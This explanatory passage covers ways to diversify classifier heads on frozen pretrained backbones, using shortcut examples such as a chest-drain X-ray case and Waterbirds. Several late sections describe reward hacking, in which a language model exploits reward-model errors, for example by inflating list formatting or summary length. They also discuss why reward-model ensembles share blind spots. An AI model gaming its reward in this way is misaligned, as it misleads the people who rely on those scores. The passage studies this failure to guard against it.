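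Labels help, but less than one might expect. Of the 400 images where the heads disagree, the drain head is right on about 275 and the bedside head on about 125. If the user labeled sixteen of these images at random, the drain head would typically get eleven right. The user would then select the drain head, which is the original shortcut, though its five errors should make the user suspect that neither head follows the intended concept.

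Patients with an untreated collapse matter most, but the sixteen labelled images would include only one of them on average. Of the 200 untreated collapses, 175 are among the 1,400 images where both heads predict "no collapse", so a doctor who labels only disagreements would never see them. Labelling a few random images where the heads agree would be a useful precaution. Among those where both heads predict "no collapse", about one in eight would show an untreated collapse.

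### Testing for a missing concept

The most direct test is to train a linear head on correct labels, called a supervised probe, and measure its accuracy on fresh images. This estimates the highest accuracy that diversified linear heads could achieve. In the X-ray case, the hospital should train and test the probe on patients without drains, so that it cannot use the drain to predict the label. Labels from the source data would be useless here, because a probe could fit them perfectly by detecting the drain.

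With a hundred test images, half of them showing a collapsed lung, the accuracy estimate would have a margin of error of up to about 10 points. A high score would show that a linear head can detect the concept, provided no patient appears in both the training and test sets. Control tasks can help check for memorisation. A low score is harder to interpret. If a larger head succeeded on the same features, that would show that they contain the concept in a form a linear head can't detect. If both heads failed, the features might lack the concept, or they might represent it too weakly to learn from so few labels. Accuracy that keeps rising as the hospital adds labels would suggest that the concept is present but weakly represented.

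If nobody can label the intended concept, the hospital cannot run this test. It could only probe for related details that people can label, such as other faint outlines in the lungs. Success would show that the features retain details of that kind, and failure would be a warning that they may also lack information about a collapsed lung, but neither result would be conclusive about the collapsed lung itself.

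Comparing the probe with a fine-tuned model shows how much accuracy is lost by freezing the backbone. In Koishigarina and colleagues' test with simple shapes, the difference was only 3 points. A large difference would suggest that the images contain information that the frozen features lack or that a linear head cannot extract from them. If the fine-tuned model also fails, the images may not show the concept clearly, or there may be too few labels.

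This comparison also needs correct labels. If the hospital fine-tuned on its source labels alone, both models could score 100 per cent by detecting the drain, and their equal scores would not show whether the pretrained model lacked the concept. The hospital could instead run the diversification method with a trainable backbone and check for new disagreements. But a trainable backbone can also produce meaningless disagreements, so someone would still have to recognise which ones reflected the missing concept.

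A second backbone can reveal a gap without labels, even if no one knows in advance what is missing. The hospital could copy Tong and colleagues' search by looking for pairs of X-rays that are very similar in the frozen features but clearly different in another network's features. A radiologist would then describe how the X-rays in each pair differ. If one shows a collapsed lung and the other does not, the frozen backbone may be missing the intended concept, and a small set of labels could confirm this.

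Many pairs would probably differ in irrelevant ways, such as contrast or cropping. The thresholds of 0.95 and 0.6 would also need adjusting, since typical similarities vary between networks and kinds of image. Finding no relevant pairs would be only weak evidence that the first network has the concept, because both networks might lack it. This is more likely if they were trained on similar data, so the second backbone should be trained differently, as DINOv2 was in the comparison with CLIP.

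Another test that needs no labels is to generate an image from the feature vector alone. *un²CLIP* uses such images to help explain why CLIP matches some pairs wrongly. If a dog that faces left in the original repeatedly faces right in the generated images, the features may not record orientation. However, the generator may have failed to use information that was there. It can also invent plausible details, so a single correct image proves little. A generator that ignored orientation would still get it right about half the time.

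Both tests still depend on a person who can recognise the concept when it appears. If nobody can, a second backbone can show that the first has lost some information, but not whether that information includes the intended concept.

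## Loosening the constraint: fine-tuning, larger heads and several backbones

If tests suggest that linear heads on the frozen features cannot represent the intended concept, the user has to loosen the restriction by fine-tuning the backbone, using larger heads, or adding features from other backbones. Each change lets the classifiers produce more labellings, including useful ones and some of the meaningless ones that the original restriction ruled out.

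### Fine-tuning the whole backbone

Fine-tuning changes the backbone as well as the head, so training can reach any labelling that the full network can compute. These labellings include concepts that the frozen features had discarded, but also memorised labels and rules that detect the target data and reverse their predictions on it.

Fine-tuning can damage good features even without a diversity loss. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) compared fine-tuning with linear probing, which trains only a linear head on frozen features. They trained on six datasets and tested on ten others that differed from the training data. In one case, they trained on sketches and tested on photographs, clip art and paintings.

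| Method | Accuracy on images like the training data | Accuracy on shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Linear probing, then fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Linear probing beat fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifted datasets. The other two closely replicate the data used for training.

A small example shows how the damage occurs. Suppose the correct output is x₁ + x₂ and the pretrained backbone already computes exactly this sum as its only feature. In the training data, x₂ is always 0. A linear probe learns to multiply the feature by 1 and is right on every input. Fine-tuning adjusts the head's weight v together with the backbone's weights b₁ and b₂:

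output = v · (b₁x₁ + b₂x₂)

Training starts with v = 0 and b₁ = b₂ = 1. Since x₂ is always 0 in the training data, b₂ stays at 1. With very small steps, gradient descent keeps v² − b₁² at its starting value of −1. Training ends when v · b₁ = 1, which gives v ≈ 0.79 and b₁ ≈ 1.27. Every training output is then correct, but an input with x₁ = 0 gets only 79 per cent of the correct output.

If fine-tuning instead starts from the probe's solution, v = 1, there is no error to correct and the features don't change. The two-step method in the table is based on this reasoning. On a task with 17 kinds of animal, it moved the features less than a tenth as far as ordinary fine-tuning did.

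Frozen features lose their advantage when they are poor. With an older and weaker pretrained network, fine-tuning reached 71 per cent on shifted images in the animal task, while linear probing reached 66 per cent. On satellite images, linear probing was seven points worse than fine-tuning for North America, where the training data came from, but about five points better for Africa and Europe. Both methods scored below 40 per cent on the African and European images, so neither set of features was good.

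Kumar and colleagues did not use a diversity loss. Adding one would probably make the distortion harder to control, because it brings the target images into training, so the features also change in directions that training on the source data alone would not affect. They change in whatever way makes the heads disagree, and there are no target labels to correct them. Starting from trained heads would also protect the features less than it does without a diversity loss. On Waterbirds, even a correct pair of heads has a high D-BAT loss, so D-BAT would keep changing the backbone, while DivDis should change it less.

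### Protecting some features while training others

*Freeze then Train* is a compromise between freezing all the features and fine-tuning them all. It finds the strongest directions in a pretrained network's features and freezes them, by default as a quarter of the final feature vector. A second copy of the network, trained in the ordinary way on the source labels, supplies the rest. The method then retrains the head on labelled images from the new setting.

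The frozen part guards against ordinary training losing the intended concept. In the paper's linear model, the concept and the shortcut each predict the labels with some noise, with variances n_c and n_s. Training loss is lowest when the concept receives a share

α = n_s / (n_c + n_s)

of the weight and the shortcut receives the rest. Suppose the network combines both in a single feature, and the shortcut is useless in the new setting. If the shortcut had four times the concept's noise variance, α is 0.8. Restoring the concept to full strength means multiplying the feature by 1.25, which leaves the shortcut with a weight of 0.25. If the variances are the other way round, α is 0.2 and the multiplier is 5. The shortcut then has a weight of 4 and contributes only noise, which can easily swamp the concept.

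To test this on Waterbirds, the experiments flipped some of the bird labels. The background contradicted the labels in 5 per cent of the training images throughout. The scores are accuracies after retraining the head, on whichever background gave the worse result:

| Bird labels flipped | All features trained | A quarter frozen | All frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.0% | 94.5% | 93.2% |
| 6% | 90.8% | 92.8% | 93.0% |
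| 10% | 87.6% | 92.4% | 93.1% |

These figures can't be compared with other worst-group results for Waterbirds, because they pool landbirds and waterbirds on each background. Landbirds make up 77.8 per cent of the test images on each background, so a classifier that always predicted "landbird" would score 77.8 per cent. One comparison method, CVaR-DRO, got exactly that score at the three highest noise levels.

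The last column still supports the coverage premise. The ImageNet features were not trained on Waterbirds, yet a linear head trained on them with suitable labels classified about 93 per cent of the birds correctly. With clean labels, freezing the whole backbone lowered accuracy by less than two points.

The method protects concepts already prominent in the pretrained features, but it does not reliably add missing ones. According to the paper's appendix, it might do no better than ordinary training if the intended features are too complex for unsupervised methods to extract. Under complete correlation, the trainable copy can also fit the source labels from the background alone, so training on them does not push it to learn the bird too. Anyone who combines this method with diversification should freeze the second copy before training the heads to disagree, because training on the diversity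 loss could otherwise change that copy to produce any disagreement a full network can.

### Heads of intermediate size

A hidden layer in the head makes some unreadable concepts readable without changing the backbone. For the photographs of two dogs, let a be 1 if the left-hand dog faces left and −1 if it faces right, and let b describe the right-hand dog in the same way. A head with two hidden units can compute

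score = |a + b| − 1

which is 1 if the dogs face the same way and −1 if they do not.

The same head can also learn the detect-and-flip rule. If a is 1 for water and −1 for land, and b is 1 for source images and −1 for target images, the score ab follows the background in source images and reverses it in target images. A linear head cannot compute this score from a and b as separate features. The added capacity that lets the head recover one kind of concept therefore also lets it learn the inversion, if the features distinguish source from target images. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks showed that wider hidden layers also make memorisation easier.

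Low-rank adapters, or LoRA, change the backbone itself, but only in a limited way. An adapter leaves a weight matrix W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices to it:

W′ = W + A · B

A has r columns and B has r rows. For a 768-by-768 matrix and r = 4, this means 6,144 adjustable parameters instead of 589,824. Because adapters act inside the network, they could preserve information that later layers would otherwise discard, such as the left-right position that CLIP's patch vectors contain. A larger head on the final features cannot recover what those features have lost. Although small relative to the backbone, adapters on two such matrices in each of twelve layers would have about 147,000 parameters, which could still be enough to memorise the 1,199 images in the Waterbirds target set.

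Reward models provide some evidence on intermediate capacity. They score a language model's answers by how much people are likely to prefer them, and developers use these scores to train the language model. This can lead to reward hacking, where the language model earns high scores by exploiting errors in the reward model. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles of LoRA adapters were less prone to reward hacking than ensembles of linear heads. This supports using the extra capacity when the aim is a good combined score, but it does not show that a person could understand how the members differ, which diversification also requires.

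*RewardUQ* (2026) describes another common design, which trains several small multilayer heads on the output of one pretrained language model. A penalty keeps each head close to its random starting weights so that the heads remain different. If the heads were linear, each would keep its random starting weights in directions along which the training features do not vary, because the training data would not affect them. Disagreement along those directions is a useful sign that an input is unfamiliar, but it does not correspond to a concept anyone could name.

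### Enriching the features before choosing among them

A different approach is to learn more features first and choose between concepts afterwards. In *Rich Feature Learning via Diversification*, Leng, Chen and colleagues do this with a method called DOREEN. They train several networks of the same design on the same labels and penalise features that duplicate one another, within or across networks. They then join the features into one vector and train a classifier on it.

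Its measure of diversity is a determinant. For two features with similarity s on a batch of source images, this is

det = 1 − s²

which is 0 for exact duplicates and close to 1 for very different features. The printed loss adds the determinant to a total that training minimises. That would reward duplicates, so the intended sign is presumably the opposite.

Leng and colleagues tested DOREEN on coloured handwritten digits, where colour is the shortcut. After learning the features, they trained a classifier with V-REx, a method that favours cues whose relation to the label is stable across several training sets. FeAT, one of the alternatives in the table, learns extra features by emphasising examples that earlier rounds misclassified.

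| How the features were learned | Colour predicts labels better | Digit predicts labels better | Extreme colour correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 66.0% | 81.2% | 49.0% |
| FeAT | 70.8% | 84.7% | 49.7% |
| Independently trained ensemble | 65.4% | 82.5% | 51.5% |
| Teney and colleagues' gradient penalty | 65.3% | 84.0% | 51.9% |
| DOREEN | 69.6% | 85.6% | 56.7% |

DOREEN had its clearest lead under the extreme correlation, where FeAT has few misclassified examples to emphasise, but its accuracy there was only 56.7 per cent, close to guessing between two classes. Gains on real images were modest. With a last layer retrained on suitable labels, accuracy rose from 95.1 to 96.9 per cent on Camelyon17 tumour images and from 42.0 to 45.1 per cent in the worst group of satellite images.

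Complete correlation is a problem for any diversity measure that uses only source images. Suppose one feature is 1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds, and another is 1 for water and −1 for land. They have the same value on every source image, so s is 1, the determinant is 0, and the penalty treats the two concepts as duplicates. Real features are graded, and the size of the bird can vary separately from the amount of water, which creates some difference between the features that the penalty can use. Measuring similarity on unlabelled target images would separate the concepts more directly. Leng and colleagues avoid target images because these can be expensive to obtain, so they left DivDis and D-BAT out of their comparison.

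DOREEN also starts from random weights in its basic form. If the joined features stay frozen afterwards, a diversity loss on the heads cannot change them. However, these features lack the broad pretraining that was supposed to make strong directions meaningful. Starting each network from different pretrained weights might keep more of that benefit.

### Why heads on one backbone share its blind spots

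If a backbone gives two images the same features, adding heads cannot separate them, but adding a second backbone can help if it gives them different features.

Reward models show how much a shared starting point matters even when training can change the features. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained the language model T5 five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each network into five reward models for each of three tasks, again with different seeds. At a given size, the 25 reward models for a task had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test data. But when two models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 answers, their top-scoring answers differed more than half the time on both summaries and dialogue.

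Eisenstein and colleagues compared ensembles of five models on the summarisation task. The score is how often a larger reward model preferred the chosen summary to one from the original language model:

| Reward model used to choose summaries | Preferred to the original model's summary |
|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% |
| Five models from one pretraining run | 87.3% |
| Five models from different pretraining runs | 90% |

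The larger model was trained on the same preference data, so it may share some of the ensembles' errors. Ensembles built from different pretraining runs also scored better on summaries when rated by a separate language model that had not seen those data, but there was no significant difference between the two kinds of ensemble in choosing dialogue answers. Heads on frozen features share more than these fine-tuned networks did, so their errors probably overlap more.

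Ensemble members from different pretraining runs still shared errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a dialogue model to maximise the reward from an ensemble, the share of answers in list form rose to about 50 per cent, compared with 8 per cent in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length when the ensemble rewarded quality, and became short and omitted numbers when it rewarded factual accuracy. All members of the ensembles gave these changes higher scores. The pretraining runs used the same architecture and text collection, so changing only the seed is a weak way to compensate for what a backbone misses.

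A formula in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) shows how shared errors limit an ensemble. Suppose one answer is truly better than another by 1 unit, and each of m models estimates this difference with an error of variance σ². If any two models' errors have correlation ρ, their average picks the better answer with a probability equal to the standard normal distribution function at

√( m / [ σ² (1 + ρ(m − 1)) ] )

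With σ² = 1, this gives:

| Number of models | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| 5 | 99% | 90% | 85% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 92% | 85% |

Five models with half-shared errors achieve most of the possible gain, and at a correlation of 0.9 extra models are almost useless.

Shared errors also limit diversification, even though it selects one head instead of averaging them. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that disagreement between models is informative about the errors specific to each one, but not about errors they all share. The paper also cites a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving in which using an ensemble of reward models to choose examples for labelling worked no better than choosing at random. According to Eisenstein and colleagues, Gleave and Irving suspected that the shared pretrained model was the cause.

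Sharing a backbone is popular because it saves compute and memory. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) used ten reward heads on one frozen language model, with 20,480 trainable parameters in total. The ensemble took up about 9 gigabytes, compared with roughly 90 for ten separate models.

### Choosing and joining backbones

*Explore and Exploit the Diverse Knowledge in Model Zoo for Domain Generalization* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2023) examines how the features of 35 pretrained networks change between groups of images, and defines two measures of that change. Diversity shift is roughly the share of feature values that occur in only one of the groups. Correlation shift is how much the relation between features and labels changes among the feature values that the groups share. On wildlife photographs from different locations, diversity shift ranged from 0.21 to 0.89 depending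 on the network.

A high diversity shift between source and target data would make it easy for a head to tell them apart, as the detect-and-flip rule requires. Self-supervised networks had higher diversity shift than other networks of the same architecture, so they may carry more of this risk. A user could compare the diversity shift of candidate backbones before training any heads, because estimating it requires no labels, whereas estimating correlation shift requires labels from both groups.

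Chen and colleagues note that combining the most accurate networks can give worse results than using one alone. Their method also uses weak networks, and they report that it outperforms combinations of the top models. If a weak network relies on a shortcut, its outputs help to identify which training images need more weight. A penalty also makes the main classifier's output independent of features with high diversity shift. If the shortcut predicts every label in the source data, however, there are no exceptions to give more weight, and a classifier that fits the labels cannot be independent of the shortcut. The independence penalty would then have to use target images, much as DivDis does.

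Joining the feature vectors of two backbones can remove the constraint on the heads. By Cover's formula, a linear head on one ResNet-50 can produce fewer than one in 10¹⁰⁰ of the possible labellings of the 5,754 Waterbirds images. Joining two networks of this size gives the head 4,097 dimensions, well over half the number of images, so it can produce almost all of the labellings if the features are in general position. DOREEN's joined features have the same drawback.

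Strong weight decay would limit the damage, because for a fixed limit on the weights, the bound N ≤ B²R² merely doubles if the two backbones' feature vectors have the same norm. Alternatively, each backbone could have its own heads, which keeps every head at 2,049 dimensions. No head could then use a concept that requires information from both networks, but a disagreement between heads on different backbones could reveal a concept that one backbone lacks.

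The user can also keep more than one head. *Test-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (2024) belongs to a family of methods that reweight candidate models when a few labels from the new setting become available. A simple version multiplies a head's weight by the probability it gave to each correct label. If two heads start with equal weight, and one gives 80 per cent to each of eight correct labels while the other gives 50 per cent, the first will then have about 98 per cent of the total weight.

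Reweighting the heads adds few reachable labellings, so it allows little additional arbitrary disagreement. But like choosing a single head, it cannot recover a concept that all the heads miss, and it may not separate concepts that the heads mix. If one head takes 60 per cent of its score from the bird and another takes 40 per cent, any weighted average of their scores on the same scale takes between 40 and 60 per cent from the bird.

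### Matching the change to the failure

Supervised probes can help identify which failure has occurred, so the user can make the smallest change likely to fix it. Fine-tuning is the last resort when the features lack the intended concept. It needs labelled examples in which the intended concept and the shortcut conflict, and enough of these would make diversification unnecessary because they show which concept is right.

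| Suspected failure | Change to try | Cost or new risk |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary disagreement | Stronger weight decay, fewer feature directions or more target images | A stricter limit can exclude weak concepts, and more target images may be expensive |
| Wrong salient concept | More heads that must differ from the earlier ones, with labels to choose among them | More labelling, and extra heads did not help on Waterbirds |
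| Weak concept | Partial whitening or weaker weight decay, with more target images to discourage memorisation | Noise also gains influence |
| Concept unreadable by a linear head | A small hidden layer | Memorisation and detect-and-flip become easier |
| Concept absent from one backbone | A second backbone with different pretraining and its own heads | More computation, and the second backbone may have the same gap |
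| Concept absent from every available backbone | Adapters or fine-tuning on labels that separate the concept from the shortcut, then freezing | New labels, possible damage to other features, and less need for diversification |
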